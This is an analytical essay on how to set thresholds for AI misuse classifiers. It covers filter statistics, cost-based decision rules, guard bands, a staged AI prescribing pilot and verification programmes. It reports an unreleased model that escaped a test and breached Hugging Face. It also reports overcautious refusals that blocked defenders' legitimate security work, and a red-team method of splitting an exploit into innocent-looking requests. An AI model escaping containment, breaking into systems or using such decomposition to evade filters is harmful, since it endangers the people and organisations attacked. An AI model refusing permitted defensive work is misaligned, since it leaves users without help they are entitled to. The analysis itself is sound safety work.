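The November figure combines a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks with a fall of about 40% in biology blocks. If these two areas account for all the blocks, about three-quarters of the blocks in version 5.1 must have concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

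That figure also combines data from a chat website, a coding agent and an agent for office work. The coding agent probably triggers the cybersecurity filter more often than the others, so the change in each product could differ quite a bit from the average. The figure excludes customers who use the model through the API.

The two successive 60% falls in cybersecurity blocks cannot reliably be combined into a total fall of 84%, because one figure counts interventions per session for some users and the other counts blocks in three products. The starting point is also uncertain, because the system card for 5.1 compares 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier added false alarms. Axios also lists an 85% fall in biology interventions in September, but this is probably the August update again, since the system card says that 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

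None of these figures measures how many harmless requests Fable still blocks. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions covers all the filtered areas together and includes both justified blocks and false alarms.

### Sharper classifiers and changed rules

Blocks can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because its operator has raised the threshold, so a fall alone doesn't show that accuracy has improved. In the threshold model of the previous section, a filter with a separation of 4 that catches 99% of harmful requests blocks 4.7% of harmless ones. If a better score raises the separation to about 4.8, the filter can still catch 99% while false alarms fall by 85%, to 0.7%. The operator could achieve the same fall by keeping the old score and raising the threshold, but the filter would then catch only 94% of harmful requests.

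Anthropic attributes the August change to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless biology from dual-use biology. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to detail which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable began to answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The range of forbidden requests therefore seems to have changed little. Most of the gain came from narrowing a margin that had covered nearly the whole subject.

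The September change included a new rule that lets people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic said this was part of the reason false positives had fallen by 60%, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*. Under the July rules, Fable 5 was meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

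The new line is easier to apply because a classifier can tell from a request whether it contains source code, but not whether another model could have found the same flaw. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is similarly easy to apply. But the permission also helps some attackers, since anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

A rule change can account for much of a drop in blocked requests. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 harmless requests, 40 of which were searches of source code. If the new rule frees 36 of those and a better classifier frees 24 of the other 60, blocks fall by 60%, but the classifier has cut false alarms by only 40% among the requests the rule change did not affect. The Anthropic figures that ITPro and Axios report do not include the actual split.

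The Fable 5.1 system card does include a test on work that the July rules already classed as benign. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as fixing known flaws. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of these than Opus 5 but significantly fewer than Fable 5, so the margin itself shrank. The new rule allowing searches for flaws may also have helped, because fixing a flaw looks much like searching for one, and the classifier no longer needs a margin around searches.

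Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so a penetration tester's request that falls back to Opus 4.8 is not one. Under the broader definition used here, that request is a false positive even if the classifier follows its rules perfectly.

### How many harmful requests get through

Determining whether the narrowing reduced safety would require knowing what share of harmful requests each version misses. The main text of the August announcement does not give these rates. In it, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

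There is more evidence for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This result is strong evidence only if the examples resemble what attackers send. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against this attacker.

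Outside testers had little success. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. The true rate for harmful questions could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits, and never obtained a working one from Fable 5.1 alone.

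In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, however, testers obtained an exploit by dividing the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. A weaker model then supplied the critical steps. A margin wide enough to stop this method would also block legitimate requests, because each separate request is one that the filter is supposed to allow. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

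Pogorelec reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards for version 5.2 are as robust as before, but gives no miss rate. Tests like those for 5.1 could support this claim without showing how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. Estimating that number requires finding harmful requests among the traffic that the filter passed. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has kept all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to identify false positives. Anthropic can search this traffic for misses, but keeping it gives business customers less privacy.

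### The pause in new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

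Anthropic made the opposite choice in June. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter rather than wait for a more precise biology classifier, which it estimated would delay the release by weeks or months.

That option becomes less attractive as models become more capable. Suppose a new model makes each missed request ten times as harmful. To keep the expected harm the same, the filter can miss only 0.1% of harmful requests instead of 1%. With a separation of 4, false alarms rise from 4.7% to 18% of harmless requests. Keeping them at 4.7% requires a separation of about 4.8, which means building better classifiers, and that takes time.

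A pause blocks every public request to the new model, including the great majority that no filter would have flagged. The public can still use Fable 5.2, so the pause in effect applies the fallback design to a whole model. The loss is the difference between the two models, which grows if the unreleased one keeps improving.

Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. The length of the release pause instead depends on how quickly the filters improve.

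## Choosing a margin from costs and evidence

How good a filter must be to justify a release depends on the cost of its mistakes. An operator who can estimate the costs of a false positive and a false negative, even roughly, can calculate where to start blocking.

### The cost-based threshold

Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless case, H the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that a particular case is harmful. Blocking costs B only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)B. Allowing the case has an expected cost of pH. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, advises choosing whichever decision has the lower expected cost. The operator should therefore block when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

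p > B/(B + H).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the operator blocks only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If blocking a harmless request costs $10 (B) and allowing a harmful one costs $10 million (H), the operator blocks any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Among requests right at that threshold, about a million are harmless for every harmful one, so blocking them costs about $10 million, as much as the harm it prevents.

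Estimates of H are often very rough. The table shows what happens if the true figure could be 100 times lower or higher. It uses the earlier model of a filter with a separation of 4, and assumes that 100 requests in a million are harmful.

| H | Block when p exceeds | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 20% | 0.08% |
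| $1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 62% | 0.0008% |

If H is $10 million, a margin that blocks a fifth of harmless requests is still worthwhile. Without a filter, every request would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 100 times the threshold, so the operator would do better to shut the service down. But the range from 2% to 62% is so wide that a better estimate of H could be worth more than a better filter.

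An operator can narrow H by counting only the harm that the answer adds. If an attacker can get the same help from a weaker public model, blocking the request prevents little. B depends on what happens after a block. If the operator handed blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and this cut B from $10 to about $2, the threshold would fall to one in 5 million. Both H and B depend on whose losses the operator counts.

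### Guard bands in measurement standards

Inspectors who check manufactured parts face the same choice and have standard rules for it. *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), a guide from a joint committee of standards bodies, calls the margin a *guard band*, the distance between the limit for the true value and the limit for the measured value. Its usual unit is the *standard uncertainty* u, the standard deviation of the likely error.

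A common default is a guard band of 2u. If a part can be at most 100 millimetres long and u is 0.1 millimetres, the inspector accepts readings up to 99.8. With normally distributed errors, a part that reads exactly 99.8 has a 2.3% chance of being too long, and parts with lower readings have a smaller chance.

The default contains no costs, but the cost rule shows which costs would justify it.

| Guard band | Chance that an item at the acceptance limit is bad | H/B that justifies it |
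|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 |
| 2u | 2.3% | 43 |
| 3.7u | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4.8u | 1 in 1 million | 1 million |
| 5.6u | 1 in 100 million | 100 million |

Here a hundredfold uncertainty in H changes the guard band by only about one u, which is a small loss if u is small compared with the range of useful values. The loss was much larger for the filter because many harmless requests score near its threshold. The lower rows of the table also assume that errors follow a normal distribution even far from the average, but real errors often have more outliers than that distribution predicts.

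The guide calls the probability that a bad item will pass the *consumer's risk*, and the probability that a good item will fail the *producer's risk*. In the example of the 1,000 situations, the margin of 5 cut the consumer's risk from 25% (25 of 100 unsafe situations) to zero, but raised the producer's risk from 2.8% to 5.6% (50 of 900 safe ones).

The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. In one of the guide's examples, a radar gun has an uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit before they issue a ticket, so they should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more. A developer could reasonably use the same kind of margin when closing accounts for misuse, because the more serious mistake there is punishing an innocent user. One classifier might then need a low threshold for blocking a request and a much higher one for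 banning the person who sent it.

### Combining several errors

A margin often has to cover several errors at once. If two independent errors have standard deviations of 3% and 4%, the square-root rule from the reactor example gives a combined standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5%. This is less than their 7% sum because independent errors partly cancel. When one is large and positive, the other is as likely to be negative as positive.

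If the errors have a correlation r, the combined standard deviation is

√(3² + 4² + 2r × 3 × 4),

which is 5% when r is 0, about 6.1% when r is 0.5 and 7% when r is 1. Errors that share a cause, like a car's braking and sensor errors in heavy rain, have a positive correlation. An operator who wrongly assumes independence would set a guard band of 2u at 10%. If the errors in fact move together, u is 7%, the band covers only 1.43u, and the risk at the acceptance limit is 7.7% instead of 2.3%.

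The 5% figure also assumes, as the metrology guide does, that whoever made the measurement has already corrected for every significant known bias.

If 3% and 4% are hard limits instead of standard deviations, the total error can reach 7%, and only a margin of 7% gives a guarantee. If every value within the limits is equally likely, the total exceeds 5% on the unsafe side about 4% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on H. An attacker who can influence both errors will push them in the same direction, so the operator should then allow for the full 7%.

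### The price of robustness

The gap between the two totals grows with the number of errors. Ten independent errors of 1% add up to 10% but combine to 3.2%. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to choose a margin between the two. The planner picks a number Γ and protects the plan against any Γ of the uncertain quantities reaching their worst values at once. They called the resulting loss the *price of robustness*.

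One of their examples is a knapsack problem. The planner chooses the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a total weight of 4,000, but each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than listed.

| Items that may be at their heaviest | Value of the load | Loss | Chance of exceeding the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | about 50% |
| 37 | 5,506 | 1.5% | at most 0.57% |
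| 82 | 5,408 | 3.3% | at most 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

The third column shows that nearly three-quarters of the value given up for full protection goes to removing the last 0.57% chance of an overload. Going from 37 protected items to 200 reduces the value of every load by 223. That is worthwhile only if the loss from an overload exceeds 223/0.0057, or about 39,000, which is seven times the value of the load. An overloaded aircraft could easily cause a loss that large, but an overloaded delivery van probably wouldn't.

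The probabilities come from the approximation 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where n is the number of uncertain items and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a fixed level of risk, Γ grows only with the square root of n, so the share of items that need protection shrinks as n rises. The approximation holds if the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. If one faulty scale had understated every weight by 10%, the load planned for 37 heavy items would exceed the limit.

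### Paying for better verification

An operator can shrink a margin by paying to reduce the error behind it. According to OIML, a good measurement strategy balances the cost of reducing uncertainty against the benefit of knowing the true value better. Spending should continue until the next improvement costs as much as the operating range it recovers is worth.

The first reductions in u usually recover the most usable range. In one of the guide's examples, a quantity must lie between a lower and an upper limit, and u is a quarter of the distance between them. If the inspector wants to be 95% sure that an accepted item is good, only readings in the middle 10% of the range qualify. By the same formula, halving u raises this share to about 59%, halving it again raises it to 79%, and a third halving raises it to 90%.

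This example uses the filter from the start of this section, with B at $10, H at $10 million and 100 harmful requests per million. At each separation, the operator sets the threshold using the cost rule. Costs are in thousands of dollars per million requests.

| Separation | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total | Saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,980 | 813 | 2,793 | |
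| 4.5 | 1,100 | 531 | 1,631 | 1,162 |
| 5 | 572 | 312 | 884 | 747 |
| 5.5 | 279 | 167 | 446 | 438 |
| 6 | 128 | 82 | 210 | 236 |

Suppose each step costs $500,000 to develop and the filter will handle a million requests before it needs replacing. The operator should pay for the first two steps and stop at a separation of 5, because the third would save only $438,000. About three-quarters of the saving from the first two steps comes from harmless requests the filter no longer blocks, and the rest comes from harmful requests it no longer misses.

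If the filter will handle ten million requests, every saving is ten times as large and all four steps are worthwhile. Development costs are largely fixed, so a large operator can justify a much narrower margin than a small one with the same B and H.

The same reasoning applies to reactor meters. A 1.6% uprate lets a 1,000-megawatt plant generate an extra 140,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $5.6 million if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. Reducing the remaining uncertainty by another 0.1% would add only about $350,000 a year.

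Better verification recovers little, however, if few cases lie near the limit or if it reduces the wrong kind of error.

### Loosening in stages: the Utah acne pilot

Some evidence comes only from use. An operator can start with a wide margin and narrow it as results accumulate. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The operating envelope is small. The system serves only adults, excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and can choose only from preapproved treatment plans (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

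Within this envelope, a physician's review serves as the margin, and the pilot relaxes it in three stages. *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (ABC News, 2026) gives the company's own account.

| Stage | Patients | Review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
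| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | |

Other reports differ on details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the size of stage 2 as roughly 500 more patients.

If physicians find no errors, the calculation behind the 59 failure-free tests gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. With no errors, the limits would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24%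 after all 1,250.

Whether 3% is low enough to stop approving prescriptions in advance depends on the cost of a review and the harm from a wrong prescription. A review pays for itself when the error rate p exceeds the cost of the review divided by H, the average harm from an error. If a review costs $20 and a wrong acne prescription does $500 of harm on average, the threshold is 4%, and 100 patients without an error are enough to stop. If the harm is $3,000, the threshold is about 0.67%, and the operator should keep approving in advance until about 500 patients have had no errors. Utah's schedule is sensible for a mild cream but would be too fast for a drug whose misuse puts people in hospital.

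The pilot's requirements are much weaker than the zero-error figures suggest, because they allow some disagreement with physicians. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet the first condition, although the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10%. A system that physicians agree with 92% of the time would have an 18% chance of meeting it after 100 cases. However, Nolla has reported more than 96% agreement in earlier cases, and a disagreement is often a matter of judgement rather than an error.

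The condition on adverse events has a similar weakness. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. The limits are also looser for small groups. If 25 of the 500 patients have a condition that resembles acne, and the system makes no mistakes with them, its error rate for that condition could still be 11%.

Checking prescriptions afterwards gives the same information as approving them beforehand, but it doesn't protect the patient whose prescription was wrong. Checking only a sample also gives less information. If the system treats 1,000 patients a month in stage 3, the monthly sample has 100 cases. It would almost certainly reveal a rise in the error rate to 5%, but it would miss a rise to 1% more than a third of the time. The rule that a physician sees every case with a side effect provides some of the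 missing information.

Staged loosening works only if someone can reverse it. In the Doctronic pilot, the state requires monthly reports and can change or cancel the programme if it misses safety benchmarks, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal unless a signed amendment changes them. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to include patients from the age of 13, KSL reports. Results from adults would be weak evidence for younger patients, so the state would have good reason to start them at stage 1.

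### When nobody knows the probability

The cost rule requires a value for p, and there may be no good estimate for the most serious risks. One reason is that attackers respond to the margin. At a separation of 4, the cost-based threshold lets through 0.08% of harmful requests. But an attacker who rewords a request 1,000 times has about a 56% chance of getting at least one version through, if the attempts are independent. The operator would not see this in records of ordinary misuse, because most people in those records gave up sooner.

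Catastrophic losses raise a different problem, a lack of data. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million representative trials without a failure, and nobody can run such trials for an engineered pandemic. Operators have to rely on analysis, which can be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts p at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case p is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in a million, or 1,000 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. The reactors with Crossflow meters exceeded their power limits because of an error of this kind.

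The precautionary position is that an operator should guard against severe and irreversible harm even without a reliable estimate of its probability. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a mild version for the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen a limit. The best argument for them is that an operator can recover over time from many small losses, but not from one that ends the activity or kills a large number of people. A precautionary operator sets the margin for the most capable plausible attacker and the highest plausible p, and keeps it wide until evidence rules them out.

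Defenders of expected cost reply that the strictest form of precaution would block everything. Blocking a request can lose B, and allowing it can lose H. An operator who compares only these worst outcomes blocks every request, however small p is, because H is larger than B. Similarly, the robot froze because it could not rule out any movement by a pedestrian.

Blocking can also cause severe harm. A biology filter that stops someone from designing a virus may also delay a vaccine, and a cybersecurity filter may keep a hospital from patching its software. An operator who guards against only the harm from allowing requests, or only the harm from blocking them, has already judged which is more likely or worse.

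The operator can sometimes make a decision even when the figures are uncertain. If B is $10 and H is anywhere from $100,000 to $1 billion, the operator should block a request that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful and answer one that has a 1 in 1 billion chance. Both decisions are right for every value of H in that range. The operator needs a better estimate of H only when the chance that a request is harmful falls between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million.

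For frequent and recoverable harms, the expected-cost argument is stronger, and the two approaches soon lead to the same decision as data accumulate. After 100 acne patients without an error, the average estimate of the error rate is about 1%, if every rate seemed equally likely at the start, and the upper limit is 3%. If the highest tolerable rate is 2%, an operator who goes by the average would stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. A cautious operator would wait until the upper limit fell below 2%, which takes 149 error-free patients, or 49 more reviews.

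For a harm that nobody can observe safely, ordinary use cannot reconcile the two positions, and the case for precaution is much stronger. An operator can still combine them by first capping the chance of irreversible harm and then choosing the least restrictive margin that stays within the cap. The evidence for the cap should come from skilled attackers who have time to adapt, with an allowance for flaws in the tests themselves. If the operator caps false alarms first, as Anthropic's researchers did with the first Constitutional Classifiers, the risk of a catastrophe depends on the classifier's accuracy and has no set limit. If no filter can meet the cap without blocking most of the useful requests, the operator has to withhold the capability until a better filter exists.

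## Who bears the cost and who should set the margin

The cost rule adds up every loss from a mistake, but the people who bear the losses rarely set the threshold. A false positive leaves the user without an answer or wastes their time, and may also hurt the user's customers. A false negative often harms someone who never used the system, such as a patient at a hospital that a criminal attacks with a model's help. The developer bears part of the loss from both, through cancelled subscriptions after false positives and lawsuits, bad publicity or government action after false negatives.

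### A threshold based on the developer's own costs

For the filter in the previous section, a false alarm costs $10 and a missed harmful request costs $10 million, so the operator should block any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

Now suppose the developer bears 50% of the blocking costs and 1% of the harm. A false alarm then costs the developer $5, and a missed harmful request costs it $100,000. If the developer considers only its own costs, it blocks a request only when the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 20,000.

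Fear of blame has the opposite effect and makes the developer block more answers. If a scandal over one harmful answer would cost the developer $100 million, ten times the harm itself, the developer starts blocking answers when the chance of harm reaches 1 in 20 million.

| Costs that set the threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total cost to everyone, per million requests |
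|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 20% | 0.08% | $2.8 million |
| Developer's, with 1% of the harm | 3.4% | 1.5% | $15.2 million |
| Developer's, with fear of blame | 46% | 0.005% | $4.7 million |

Compared with the first row, the developer in the second row saves itself about $680,000 and costs everyone else about $13 million.

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so a developer that bore half of each would choose the right threshold. It would still invest too little in better filters. In the previous section's example, each improvement cost $500,000, and the first two saved $1,162,000 and $747,000. A developer that received half of those savings would pay for only the first improvement. The developer that bears 1% of the harm would pay for neither, because its own losses total only about $318,000.

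Real developers feel both pressures. For example, fear of blame is probably why Anthropic added a stricter cybersecurity classifier after the June export controls.

### Defenders refused help

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It entered through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The security team wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable.

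The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The team finished the analysis in hours and said it would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that the team's use of a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack.

According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), the attacker turned out to be an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's safeguards for that test. Hugging Face therefore suffered from one developer's failure to contain a model and another's overly broad filter, and had no say in either.

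Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls the time that defenders lose to such refusals a "safety penalty" that attackers don't face. Talos offers incident-response services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Bianco also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its own account. The company says the switch was beneficial because the attacker's data and the credentials never left its systems, and that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models.

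Bianco's better point is that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because it works with open-weight models every day. A hospital or a small manufacturer could hardly have set up such a model during an attack.

Less dramatic refusals may be more common. An engineer describes one in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). In November he asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. He switched to GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the repair.

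Anthropic's rules let anyone patch known flaws, so this may have been a false positive even by the company's own definition. But the same rules restrict exploit validation, which is often part of a repair. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, who argues that a tester can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A rule that allows testers to search for flaws but not exploit them therefore permits only part of their job.

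Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents these losses as routine, saying that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

Biologists lose less per request because their requests fall back to a weaker model, but this affects most of their professional work. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, it said that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research and drug development. Much of that work closely resembles weapons research. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic part of snake venom. If the filter delays a treatment, it could eventually harm patients as well as researchers.

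### Switching to open-weight models

Critics say strict filters drive honest users to open-weight models without weakening criminals. Hugging Face and the engineer both switched after a refusal. The head of the security company RemoteThreat told InternetUA's source that such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models, especially GLM.

These accounts show that some defenders switch, but not how many. Refusals are only one reason they do. Crowdfense, a company whose staff find vulnerabilities and write exploits, does that work on local systems to keep its material private, since an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars. It would probably do so even if commercial models never refused.

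Developers could measure the effect from their own records. For instance, Anthropic could check whether Fable use rose more after the August update among accounts that had often triggered the biology filter than among similar accounts that had rarely triggered it.

Even a large shift would not automatically justify a looser filter. When an open-weight alternative exists, a block does less harm to legitimate users because they can go elsewhere, but it also prevents less harm because attackers can do the same. If both effects fall to a tenth of their size, the right threshold does not change.

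The critics' case is strongest if attackers switch models more easily than defenders, who may need approval from their legal and security departments to do so. Suppose that open-weight models reduce H from $10 million to $1 million but B only from $10 to $5. The threshold then rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000, and the filter should block about 11% of harmless requests instead of 20%.

How far H falls depends on how good the alternatives are. Bianco says open-weight models have closed most of the gap with closed models in reasoning, but in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated they were still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A filter on the best closed models can therefore keep some abilities from attackers for about half a year. Defenders benefit from that delay only if they can use those abilities in the meantime.

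### Unequal losses between groups

Margins can also affect groups of people differently, even when the operator applies the same threshold to everyone. In 2020 Erik Jones and colleagues studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Across five image and text datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy but tended to widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining answers fell as the classifier abstained more.

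This happens when a model relies on a clue that misleads it about one group. If most water birds in the training photos appear over water, the model may be confidently wrong about a water bird on land. Abstention removes only low-confidence answers, so these errors remain.

In a hypothetical example, each of a model's answers has a score that is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The score's distance from zero is the model's confidence, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1. The scores average 1 for 90% of people and −0.25 for the other 10%. Within each group, they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

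| | Accuracy without abstention | Share answered with abstention | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Minority | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Everyone | 80% | 50% | 91% |

With the margin in place, members of the minority get fewer answers, and the answers they get are worse than before. An operator who saw only the last row would miss this and consider the margin a success. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

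Answer sets can have a similar effect. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues, whose earlier trial found that conformal sets help people, asked participants to classify images, texts and sound recordings, and gave some participants answer sets to help them. The sets widened the differences in accuracy between groups. Sets with equal coverage for every group, which researchers had proposed as the fair standard, widened them further.

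Equal coverage requires longer lists for groups that are harder for the model, and long lists help people least. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving all groups lists of similar size instead, which led to smaller differences between groups in their experiments. But the lists for the harder groups will then omit the right answer more often, which matters most when people have to choose from the list.

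### Access for verified users

Checking who the user is adds information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose one request in a million from verified users is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. If the filter and the harm from each kind of error stay the same, the operator should block 2.3% of verified users' harmless requests instead of 20%.

Anthropic expanded its cybersecurity programme to three tiers in October 2026. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

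| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

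Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof for the second tier. A small firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent work sample or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review third-tier applications together.

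By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems. Security firms need separate approval, which takes about a week, for each service they sell. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. In spring 2026, organisations whose contracts ruled out data retention could not join, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can now join and keep the exemption for internal work. For others, the condition is a burden, since security teams handle stolen passwords and details of unrepaired flaws.

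OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, now operates under the name Daybreak. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes trusted accounts harder for criminals to take over. The programme excludes people under 18 and is unavailable in some regions. Its June terms excluded work for customers and did not include zero data retention by default, according to OpenAI's overview.

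Approved users in both programmes may still encounter some refusals. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

Verification can also introduce errors. OpenAI removed some users' access because of a fault in its process, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports being refused after passing the identity check. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so a mistaken denial of access can be harder to correct than a blocked request.

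Biology programmes depend more on institutions. OpenAI asks applicants for an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements. In describing that programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life sciences professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards.

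These rules leave out many harmless people, including students, independent biologists, new security firms, and researchers whose country or legal name causes trouble in an identity check. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds to this group organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which it treats more cautiously, and organisations whose governments might force them to hand over access.

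Defenders who didn't apply in time are also excluded. The attacker who breached Hugging Face needed only a weekend to spread through several clusters, so even a two-day decision could come too late. Developers could reduce this loss by giving known organisations temporary access in an emergency and reviewing their work afterwards.

### Developers, customers and insurers

Even with verification, someone has to decide how strict the filter should be for each tier. At present that is mostly the developer. It has the best information, because it can see the scores, the traffic and the new attacks, and it can change a threshold within days. But the mismatch in costs described above can bias its decision. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether the developer leans toward strictness or leniency, because they seldom see the share of harmful requests that its filter misses.

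Customers know their own work best. Bianco wants security teams to have what he calls "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI may do. This makes sense when the customer bears the harm. If a robot's mistakes only spoil a factory's own products, the factory owner can reasonably decide how often the robot stops to ask for help. Giving customers the final say fails for misuse, because the attacker is also a customer. Customers should therefore be free to make a margin stricter, but should be allowed to loosen it only where they would bear the harm.

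An insurer could charge the developer a regular premium for rare future harm. In the example at the start of this section, expected harm per million requests is about $0.8 million with the threshold based on everyone's costs and $14.9 million with the loose one. Premiums based on expected harm would give the developer a strong reason to tighten the filter and an equally strong reason to let the insurer measure how much the filter misses.

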